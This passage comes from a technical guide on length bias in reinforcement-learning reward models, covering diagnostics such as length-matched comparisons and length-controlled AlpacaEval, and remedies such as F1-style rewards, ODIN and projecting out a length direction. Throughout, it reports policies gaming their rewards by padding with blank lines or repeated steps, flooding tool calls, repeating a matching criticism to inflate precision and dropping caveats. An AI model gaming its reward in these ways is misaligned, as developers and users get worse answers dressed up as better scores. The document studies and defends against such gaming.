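Pooling can also make a failed correction look successful. Fein and colleagues tested an earlier method that adjusts rewards for length across all prompts at once. On their five reward models, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, while the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The within-prompt figure matters more for training with GRPO, which compares outputs for the same prompt with each other.

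An average over prompts can hide opposite biases, so it helps to look at more than one number. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) samples 50 responses per prompt, ranks them by reward and plots the average length at each rank. *PIKA* (2025), which used a reward model to help build a training dataset, reports that the longest of five candidates won on 30.8% of prompts and concludes that length was not the dominant factor. That is still about one and a half times the 20% expected by chance. To detect a bias towards short outputs, one can measure how often the shortest candidate wins.

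If a reward has several parts, each part's correlation with length needs to be measured separately. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separated criteria that require something to be present from criteria that require something to be absent. Across 500 prompts and eight training checkpoints, longer responses met more of the presence criteria, but length had almost no relation to meeting the absence criteria. Responses nearly tripled in length during training.

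None of these correlations shows that length caused the score. Lin found correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 between length and marks among answers to the same question, but a comparison between the models that wrote the answers gave no evidence that the graders preferred longer ones. In mathematics, wrong solutions are often longer than correct ones, so even a perfect reward would correlate negatively with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether the correlation should be zero, since people often have good reasons to prefer detailed answers.

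### Comparing outputs of equal length

A stricter test compares outputs only within narrow bands of length, as Singhal and colleagues did for WebGPT. They calculated the gain in reward that remains at equal length as

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar{R}_b^{\text{after}} - \bar{R}_b^{\text{before}}\right)$$

where $n_b$ is the number of outputs in band $b$, $N$ is the total, and the two averages are the rewards in that band after and before training. To test for a bias towards short outputs, a developer would use the same formula and see how much of the gain disappears.

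The method needs outputs from both models in the same length bands. On WebGPT, the two models' outputs overlapped little in length because the average length had more than doubled. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a policy that a stronger KL penalty had kept at about 120 tokens, and 15% of the gain remained instead of 2%. Outputs of equal length can still differ in content, so the remainder is not a pure measure of quality.

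Matching lengths can also show that length is a symptom of a problem rather than its cause. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), models trained on checklists of criteria gave less appropriate answers than before the training. A length-matched variant wrote answers that were 42% shorter but no more appropriate. The researchers attribute the problem to adding up separate criteria. They also compared the ordinary checklist-trained model with one trained on their revised reward, giving both the same budget of 2,048 tokens. The model trained on the revised reward won 83% of the decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science.

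### Changing the length and keeping the content

The most direct test is to lengthen or shorten an answer and score it again. To test this on mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each problem 100 times, and picked one correct and one wrong solution. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be two to three times as long. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

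| Reward model | Original correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Allen AI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

A correlation test would have missed the penalties in the last four rows. On sampled solutions to problems of the same kind, these models' within-prompt correlations were between −0.024 and 0.030, probably because sampled solutions to one problem seldom differ in length as much as the original and padded versions did. But a policy in training can drift well outside the range of lengths it started with.

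When a language model edits a text to change its length, it changes other things too. In *RATE* (2024), Reber, Richardson and colleagues rewrote responses to reverse their sentiment, then rewrote them again to restore it. The rewards did not return to their original values, so the rewriting had changed something else, such as typos or tone. To correct for this, they compare the two rewrites and leave out the original.

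Suppose a long answer scores 6.0, a shortened version scores 6.5, and lengthening that version again raises the score to 7.0. Comparing the original with the shortened version suggests that the reward model penalises length by 0.5. Comparing the two rewrites suggests that it rewards length by 0.5, which would mean that rewriting alone added 1.0.

This method is valid if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the edited attribute. The first condition is doubtful for length, since shortening tends to remove details and lengthening tends to invent them. Still, the method could help with the test on mathematics problems, which compared padded solutions that had been through a rewriter with originals that had not. Some of the penalty may reflect the rewriter's style or mistakes. Shortening the padded solutions again and scoring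 the results would help separate those effects from the effect of length.

Fein and colleagues found other biases in all five models. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one dropped by 22.6 points on average. A policy could therefore earn more reward by leaving out caveats, which would shorten its answers even if the reward model had no length bias. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement higher in 24% to 63% of cases, counting only questions they otherwise judged correctly. Their accuracy also depended on where the correct option stood in a list, and their rewards correlated weakly with how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models. The study used the reward models to compare and select answers but trained no policy on them, so it cannot show how far a policy would exploit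 each bias in training.

### What to plot during training

At each checkpoint, a developer should plot the average output length, its spread, the reward, and a measure of quality that is not part of the reward. When length falls, the other curves help explain why.

| Reward | Independent quality | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Gaming |
| Rises | Holds or improves | Useful conciseness |
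| Flat | Holds | Loss of text that did no work |
| Flat or falls | Falls | A fault in the training method |

Even a large change in output length is ambiguous on its own. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) shows average length falling almost to zero under plain GRPO, growing without limit when the researchers removed a length penalty from their own reward, and staying steady under their full reward. They interpret the collapse as a shortcut. The length curve would look the same if the model had dropped reasoning it did not need, so their interpretation depends on the accuracy results.

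The spread of output lengths shows whether the policy still adapts to the prompt. Arora and Zanette's length penalty shortened solutions far more on easy problems than on hard ones, as a developer would hope. If outputs for easy and hard prompts become the same length, the policy has probably settled on a template, like the policy that answered every competition problem with the same opening sentence.

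The quality measure has to give credit for coverage. An error count falls automatically when outputs are shorter, and a format check can miss a complete failure. In Ahmadi and colleagues' failed run, 99.3% of the outputs still contained an answer in the required form. Tan's hack rate, which counts tampering, would also have missed this failure. Even a good measure shows only that two curves moved together, so finding the cause requires a second run with one part of the reward changed.

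### An audit for padding

Ahmadi and colleagues also checked a successful policy for the opposite fault. A large language model wrote 50 candidate rewards, each of which was added to three fixed rewards for format and correct answers. The best candidate gave 3 points for at least three non-empty lines of reasoning, whatever they contained. Accuracy reached 64.9% with it, compared with 43.8% for the fixed rewards alone.

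The researchers expected a policy that padded its reasoning to write at least as many lines when it was wrong as when it was right. Instead, correct outputs averaged 6.47 lines and wrong ones 5.51. Arithmetic appeared in 63% of the lines in correct outputs and 51% of those in wrong ones. The researchers concluded that the evidence did not support the simplest kind of padding, but acknowledged that it did not rule out subtler kinds.

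The audit could miss padding. It was meant to detect empty lines, but the reward's code ignores them, so adding them would have earned nothing. A policy that added two useless remarks to every output would still write more lines when it was right. The audit also did not compare the policy with one trained on the fixed rewards alone. If the policy trained without the bonus also wrote about six lines per question, the bonus had probably not caused padding. Another test would be to delete the lines without arithmetic and check whether the answer changed.

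The same figures could be a sign that some wrong outputs stopped too early. The audit has only one output per question, so it cannot separate the effect of stopping early from differences between the questions.

### Length-controlled evaluation

Comparing finished models usually requires a judge, which may itself have a length bias. AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, uses a language model to compare the tested model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The score is the win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, had a win rate against its own standard answers of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

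Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choice. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that $m$ wins is

$$\text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\text{std}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

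The $\theta$ terms represent each model's general quality, $\phi$ the effect of the difference in length $\ell$, and the last term how well each model performs on instructions of difficulty $\gamma_x$. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. The result estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

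Suppose the quality and difficulty terms add up to 0.4, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. The predicted probability of winning is 45%, and the length-controlled probability is 60%.

With this correction, the GPT-4 model's win rate varied only from 41.9% with the concise instructions to 51.6% with the detailed ones. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

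The correction can overrate a model that writes too little, because it can attribute losses to length when missing content caused them. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters. They spared only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Limiting the size of $\phi$ reduced the latter to 12.2%. Developers who suspect omissions should therefore check both rates, as *PIKA* reports them, along with the average length.

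*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's length-controlled win rate still varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. It argues that many prompts have no single right length, and that evaluations should state a length in the prompt. Fein and colleagues still used the length-controlled rate in 2026, but caution that an adjustment learned over all instructions may be wrong for a particular instruction.

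Equal token budgets, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, stop a model from winning by writing more than its rival is allowed to, but not from stopping far below the limit. To detect this, a developer needs prompts on which people prefer the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two length corrections lowered the correlation between reward and length but more than doubled the failure rate on such prompts.

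## How to correct a length bias

A developer who finds a length bias can change what the reward measures, remove the influence of length from a learned reward model, or reward length directly. Changing what the reward measures is usually safest, because a policy can reach any required length with useless text. But it requires the developer to know the most about what a good output contains.

### Rewarding precision and coverage together

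A score that measures only precision favours an output with one safe item, and a score that measures only coverage favours an output with everything in it. The F1 score combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its inputs. Suppose an output has $n$ items, the reader needs $m$ items, and $k$ of the needed items are in the output. Precision is then $P = k/n$, recall is $R = k/m$, and

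$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2k}{n+m}$$

The table applies this to a question whose full answer has ten items.

| Output | Precision | Recall | Plain average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe item | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 100 items, including all ten needed | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Ten items, five of them needed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ten items, eight of them needed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

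With a plain average of precision and recall, writing only one item or writing a hundred scores higher than an attempt that gets half the items right, so a weak policy could learn to do either. F1 scores that attempt far above both.

It also follows from the formula that adding an item raises the expected F1 when the probability $q$ that the reader needs it is greater than half the current F1. For the output with one safe item, any item with a better than 9% chance is worth adding, whereas under precision alone no uncertain item could raise the score. The threshold never exceeds 50%, so adding an item that is more likely than not to belong always raises the expected F1. Under recall alone the threshold is zero, and the policy gains from adding anything that might count.

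Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, saw this happen. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools, for example to look up a compound's identifier and then its molecular weight. Each question had a reference list of calls, 3.15 on average. When the reward was the share of those calls that the policy made, it made 18.33 calls per question, and about half of them repeated a tool it had already used. It used 98% of the required tools, but only 20% of its calls matched the list, compared with 85% before training. In 97% of cases it used up its budget without giving an answer. (The stated budget is 16 calls, so some turns probably contained more than one.)

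With three different F1 rewards, the policy averaged between 3.06 and 3.16 calls and never ran out of budget. The version that also checked each call's arguments gave 94% precision and 90% recall. Another version compared only sets of tool names, so it did not penalize repeated calls, yet the policy rarely repeated a tool. Training lasted only 100 steps, which may have been too short for the policy to learn to exploit this.

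An F1 reward protects only the parts of the output that it scores. The version that checked arguments did not score the final answer. When Dariani and colleagues used it to train a Llama model that had already learned from examples, the model's tool F1 rose from 94.8% to 95.9%, but its share of correct answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. That share rose by about three points on two other models, so the reward does not always lower accuracy.

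### Precision in open-ended answers

A program can match tool calls to a list, but a sentence in an open-ended answer may address several points or none. Ryu and colleagues adapted F1 to such answers in a reward called FORK. Recall is the weighted share of a checklist's points that the answer covers. To measure precision, a language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence and marks which points each sentence helps to address. The sentences that address a point share one credit equally. A sentence counts towards precision if it is factually correct and its total credit reaches a threshold that the grading model sets for each answer.

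Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If only one sentence covers a point, it gets full credit and counts, but if three sentences repeat the point, each gets a third of the credit and none counts.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with several rewards. GPT-5.4 graded the answers and compared each with the original model's. The lengths are probably in characters, since training limited the text to 2,000 tokens.

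| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added to the checklist | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Overall preference of a language model | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK with F1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The 10.6% win rate that the abstract compares with FORK comes from the best coverage reward, which added new criteria during training. The standard coverage reward did worse. The two general criteria in the third row, factual correctness and no padding, hardly helped, probably because the rest of the checklist still mostly rewarded adding content.

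The harmonic mean mattered too. When Ryu and colleagues averaged precision and recall instead, recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2% and precision rose only from 53.2% to 55.3%. The policy had given up content in exchange for a little more precision, as the plain average in the first table allows. A more general formula can protect coverage further:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Values of $\beta$ above 1 give recall more weight than precision. With $\beta = 1.25$, recall was 35.8%, the same as with the coverage-only reward, and answers were less than half as long. With $\beta = 2$, both recall and precision were lower than with 1.25.

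The win rates are less reliable than the lengths because they depend heavily on the judge's instructions. One variant of FORK, which used precision criteria written before training, won 20.7% of comparisons under the main instructions and 88.6% under another set. Ryu and colleagues present the second set as evidence of robustness but do not report the coverage rewards under it.

F1 can still favour short outputs if the checklist is incomplete. A correct and useful sentence that addresses no listed point counts as padding, so deleting it raises the reward. Ryu and colleagues mention a reward for video captions that gives partial credit to correct details missing from the reference, which would weaken this incentive.

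### When the policy repeats itself

F1 also depends on how the grader counts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to criticise two answers and choose the better one. Leading models gave flawed criticism with 20% to 30% of their correct choices, because a model can often guess which of two answers is better. The researchers therefore added a bonus for criticism that resembled a human critic's.

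The researchers first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model began to write too many criticisms, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. The researchers do not report how many criticisms it wrote.

A test on fixed examples would not have predicted this. On 49 examples with hand-checked labels, recall agreed with the labels at least as often as F1 did with each of three language models as the grader. Those examples presumably contained no floods of criticism, since no model had yet been trained on the recall reward.

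F1 stopped the model from writing too many criticisms, but in longer training runs it learned to repeat the same one many times. Suppose one of its four criticisms matches the human critic's, which gives a precision of 25%. If the grader counts every copy, writing the matching one five more times raises precision to six out of nine, or 67%. Wang and colleagues therefore told the grader to check for repeated arguments first. FORK's formula provides a similar protection by splitting credit among repeated sentences.

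### Removing length from a reward model

F1 requires a list of what the output should contain, which a reward model trained on human preferences doesn't have. Researchers have tried to remove the effect of length from these models' scores.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) corrects for length bias with a reward model that has two outputs, called heads. Both heads compute a score from the same internal representation of the text. During training, the heads together learn to predict which answer people preferred, while extra loss terms push one head's score to track length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it. The trainer then discards the length head and uses the other as the reward.

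To test the method, the researchers plotted each policy's score against the average length of its answers. At the same length, policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary set-up included a length penalty and limits on extreme rewards. A stronger KL penalty also kept answers short but lowered their scores. The experiments dealt with the preference for long answers typical of reward models at the time. In principle, the same design would also remove a preference for short ones.

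Fein and colleagues developed a method that corrects a finished reward model without retraining it. A reward model turns each text into a vector $h$, a list of numbers, and computes the reward from that vector. The researchers averaged the vectors of padded correct solutions and subtracted the average for concise correct solutions to the same problems. The result, scaled to a length of one, is a direction $p$ that separates wordy solutions from concise ones. They then remove the part of every vector that lies along $p$:

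$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

Here is an example with vectors of only two numbers, the first representing length and the second correctness. The reward is the second number minus half the first.

| Solution | Vector | Reward | Reward with length removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | (1, 3) | 2.5 | 3 |
| Correct, padded | (5, 3) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Wrong, concise | (1, 2) | 1.5 | 2 |

Before the correction, the wrong solution scores higher than the padded correct one. If the reward model added half the first number instead of subtracting it, the same operation would remove that bias too. A developer therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the bias favors short or long outputs.

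On grade-school math problems, the correction reduced both the older DeBERTa model's preference for padded solutions and the newer models' penalty on them. It did not lower accuracy on concise solutions or significantly lower accuracy on RewardBench 2. Fein and colleagues also used the method to reduce the penalty on answers that begin by expressing doubt. After the correction, every model preferred direct answers on questions it had judged correctly and hedged answers on questions it had judged wrongly. This could remove one incentive for a policy to delete caveats. The method worked less well on flattery and on preferences for a particular model's style, which a single direction doesn't capture well.

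One language model wrote all the padded solutions, so the direction may reflect that model's wordy style as well as length. It is also unknown whether a policy trained on the corrected rewards would exploit any remaining bias.

### When length carries information

The main objection to removing length from a reward is that the reward may then undervalue useful detail. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work which found that length corrections often go too far and worsen results. They also cite a study that explains the preference for long answers by how desirable and informative the answers are, rather than by length alone.

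They reply that they want to remove the effect of length only between equally correct answers, so they compute the direction from pairs of such answers. The corrected reward can still be higher for extra content if the reward model represents content separately from padding. Such separation is more plausible for mathematics, where padding adds nothing to a solution, than for open questions, where longer answers usually have more content. For open questions, a developer could use pairs in which the longer answer only repeats the shorter one.

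The objection applies more strongly to ODIN, because its training pushes the reward's correlation with length towards zero whatever causes it. Some of the value of useful detail may therefore end up in the discarded head. Chen and colleagues can reply that the correction did not lower quality overall, since their policies scored higher at the same length. But the answers in their experiments averaged roughly 200 to 280 tokens, and the result may not hold for tasks that need much longer answers.

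### Rewarding length directly

The simplest way to address outputs that are too short is to require a minimum length. This gives the policy an incentive to reach the minimum but not to add anything useful.

In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) rewarded length when they trained small models to write out their reasoning about charts. An output earned one point for being between 150 and 400 tokens long, one for using the right format and one for a correct answer. With these three rewards alone, a wrong answer within the length range and a correct one that is too short each earn two points if both use the right format. Some policies reached the required length by adding blank lines or repeating the same step. This padding usually began early in training and could cause a collapse from which the policy never recovered.

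The researchers noticed the problem mainly in small models that did not reliably write out their reasoning and suddenly had an incentive to write much more. They therefore split the length reward into two steps, with half a point from 100 tokens and the full point above 150. A policy whose outputs average 90 tokens can then earn half a point by adding about 10 tokens, rather than nothing until it adds more than 60. They also gave zero reward to outputs with more than five line breaks in a row, which catches long runs of blank lines but not repeated steps or other filler.

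Other parts of the reward gave credit for naming the chart type, for reconstructing the data behind it, and for reasoning that resembled a reference solution. The table shows the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model on two sets of questions.

| Training | ChartQA | ChartFC (yes-or-no questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Correct answer, format and length | 76.7% | 58.6% |
| The same, with chart type and data | 81.8% | 63.9% |
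| The same, with resemblance to reference reasoning | 84.6% | 77.6% |

These results don't isolate the effect of the length reward, but the checks on content clearly added more than the three basic rewards did. Rewarding resemblance to a reference reduces the incentive to write filler, so it may have prevented more gaming than the line-break check. Sinha and colleagues did not measure how much the staged thresholds and the line-break check each contributed.

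A length reward can also depend on how long one part of an output is relative to another. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, found that answers to open-ended questions grew longer during training while the reasoning before them stayed thin. They introduced a penalty that is zero until the answer is 512 tokens longer than the reasoning, then rises linearly to 1 at a difference of 2,048. A 2,000-token answer loses 0.84 if it follows 200 tokens of reasoning and nothing if it follows 1,500.

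This penalty avoids a fixed minimum length, but a policy could escape it by padding its reasoning. Zeng and colleagues report that training became more stable and that the reasoning was coherent and meaningful. Their method also included mathematics and science problems, where reasoning helps produce a correct answer. Those problems may have kept the reasoning useful, which the penalty alone could not do.

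### Choosing a remedy

The table compares the main remedies, including the multiplicative penalties that developers use to shorten reasoning.

| Remedy | What it needs | Bias it guards against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1-style reward | A list of what the output should contain, and a reliable grader | Short and long | The grader counts repeats, or the list omits useful content |
| Separate length head | Preference data and a newly trained reward model | Long in tests, either in principle | Useful detail loses credit along with length |
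| Removing a length direction | Paired texts and access to the reward model's vectors | Short and long | The direction also captures style or content |
| Minimum length or length reward | A suitable target length | Short | The policy adds filler or repeats itself |
| Multiplicative length penalty | A trustworthy score for the task | Long | A quick guess earns more if it is nearly as accurate |
| Adding a missing requirement | Knowledge of what the bad outputs lack | Whichever bias the gap caused | The reward has another gap |

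To choose a correction, a developer can ask whether a short output would be acceptable if filler brought it up to the right length. If not, the short length is only a symptom, and the reward should check for whatever is missing. Cheng and colleagues did this by adding true answers for some of their mathematics problems, and Tan did it by filtering out weak specifications. If the bias comes from an error in a formula, correcting the formula is better still, as Nakov and colleagues did with BLEU+1's brevity penalty.

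Adjusting for length makes more sense when length itself matters, such as when every token costs money. It is also reasonable when a reward model has a known bias and nobody can list what a good answer should contain. A staged minimum length can help a weak model at the start of training, when it writes too little for a content check to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. The developer should reduce the length reward once the content check gives a useful signal, or the policy will still earn reward for filler.

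A length reward also makes lost content harder to detect. A sudden fall in average length is normally a sign that outputs may be losing content, but a policy rewarded for length can keep the average steady by replacing the lost content with filler. The developer then has to rely on a separate measure of coverage.
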